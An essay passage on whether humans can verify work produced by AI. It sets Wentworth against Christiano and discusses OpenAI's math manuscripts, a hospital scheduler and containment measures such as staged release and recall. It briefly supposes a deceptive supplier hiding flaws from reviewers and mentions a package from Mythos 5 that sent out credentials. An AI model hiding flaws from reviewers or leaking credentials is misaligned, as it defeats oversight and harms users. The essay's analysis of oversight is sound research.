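Many plans for using advanced AI assume that people can check work they could not have done themselves, which Wentworth argues in his post is not true in general. He thinks examples such as passwords, which are easier to verify than to guess, mislead people because they come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that finishes, which anyone can do, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes.

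Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that people rely on the asymmetry whenever they delegate, because it is easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to tell that software is useful than to write it. If a customer asks for a program that finishes and can't tell whether the one they receive does, they can ask for a clearer one. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile just over six inches may be hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

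Wentworth answered that this works only when the customer can recognise a doubtful case. A supplier who wants to deceive will look for something that fools both the test and the customer. He thinks that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, and that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

Christiano agreed that it is much harder to verify arbitrary software than to write secure software. A defender has to search everywhere for a single flaw that an attacker can concentrate on hiding. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it, and AI systems can do the searching. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

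Reviewers can check reported flaws one at a time, as the curl project's team could when it sorted 45 vulnerability reports into real and false ones. But as a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out, confirming individual flaws never establishes that none are left. Christiano's standard for delegation is a meaningful chance of catching a fraud. That seems reasonable when a customer orders many small jobs and can stop using a bad supplier, but it is much too weak for a single artifact that could do severe harm before anyone could withdraw it.

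In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth expects that if he researched household items such as his fridge or keyboard in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults. He expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems. One commenter had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features when learning more about popular products.

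The two sides are partly answering different questions, because checking an output can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the person who has to do it. Both could be right about the same fridge, which may be far better than anything its owner could build and still waste electricity for years without the owner noticing. If a scheduler takes 2,000 hours to write and 200 to check, a hospital with 20 hours for the review will not finish it.

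If AI then writes the program in an hour, checking it takes longer than writing it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that better AI will not necessarily close this gap, because one improvement lets a system produce many more artifacts, but each artifact still needs its own check. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification, and firms respond by deploying unverified work. This result is theoretical, but it resembles what happened at the software company where human review declined as the number of changes grew.

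### Which artifacts are easy to check

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. A completed Sudoku takes moments to check, and anyone can see whether a website works. Reading someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a new diet is healthy would take years. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) looks at questions that require a lot of searching on the web, and compares finding an answer with checking one by the number of tool calls AI systems make. Checking was easier in most tasks, and the difference was larger for harder tasks.

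Wei also notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can let a reviewer check many solutions quickly. The hospital could compile difficult cases with known answers, including some with postponed operations, and test every scheduler it considers on them.

But somebody has to think of those cases. Wentworth doubts that exact specifications save much work, since writing down what a program should do can take as long as writing the program. CompCert gives this some support, as its definitions were about 70% as long as the compiler's algorithms. Asking an AI system to write the specification may not solve the problem either. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that language models can be better at judging a given answer than at listing every acceptable one, and that their lists can omit things without warning.

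OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts include both kinds of artifact. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and another 17 to write the proof in formal language and verify it. But a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the formal proof does not match the accompanying paper, so the computer's check is not evidence for the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the formal proof does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably not a fatal error.

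Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. According to Mint, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Christiano could point out how quickly people confirmed the error, though Wentworth could respond that nobody knows how many remain. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

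Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for outputs that have an exact requirement and whose failures people can see at once, such as a formal proof or a timetable without clashes. Wentworth's is strongest when the reviewer does not know what to look for, when someone has hidden the flaw, or when the harm appears years later. In the case of the hospital's scheduler, Christiano's argument applies to double bookings and Wentworth's to the treatment of postponed patients.

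### Limits on the artifact itself

Limiting the artifact's permissions can reduce harm from a flaw that the reviewer missed. The hospital could let the scheduler read the waiting list and write a draft timetable, and nothing else. In its 2025 list of risks in applications that use language models, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation, similarly advises granting only the permissions a task needs and having a person approve high-impact actions. This adds work, since staff must approve the timetable and send the messages to patients. Permissions also cannot prevent harm that comes through the permitted output, such as the delays in the draft timetable.

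An expiry date limits how long an artifact stays in use without a new decision. Websites prove their identity with certificates that expire. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for these certificates, voted to shorten their maximum life in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Frequent renewal takes work, and a website can become unreachable if someone forgets to renew its certificate. The hospital would need another way to schedule operations if its program expired. Expiry also achieves little if staff renew the program automatically, or if somebody with a copy removes the date.

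With staged release, only a few people use an artifact at first. If 5% of patients have an operation postponed, the flaw would affect about 500 of them in six months at one hospital, compared with about 200,000 in five years at all 40. The other 39 hospitals must wait for any benefit, and the trial helps only if the fault appears in time and somebody notices it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without staging it, and Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers.

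OpenAI is using a form of staged release for a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding the proof until they are convinced it is correct. In the meantime, other researchers can't build on any errors in the proof, but they also can't help find them.

Monitoring cannot prevent the first failure, but it can shorten the time between a failure and the response if somebody measures the right thing. The hospital might watch the average waiting time and see no change, because each patient the scheduler delays frees a place for someone else. Tracking postponed patients separately would reveal the problem within months. Somebody has to collect such figures and have the authority to act on them.

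A recall stops further use if people can find and replace the copies. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package but could not retrieve the credentials the package had sent out. If a developer publishes a model's weights, deleting the original file does not remove the copies. For the scheduler, keeping recall possible mainly requires making sure that some staff can still do the job by hand.

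Provenance records identify where an artifact came from, who approved it and which version people are using. They help people find the copies to recall, though they do not directly limit the artifact's effects. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in 2026 an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind their mathematical results. OpenAI records corrections to its manuscripts as new versions and keeps the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A mathematician who relied on a faulty version can find out what changed.

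Keeping such records takes work, and the link to the source is easily lost when someone copies a paragraph or a few lines of code without noting where they came from. The hospital group could use its records to find every hospital running the faulty scheduler. To find a later program that had learned from the scheduler's timetables, the group would also need a record of that program's training data.
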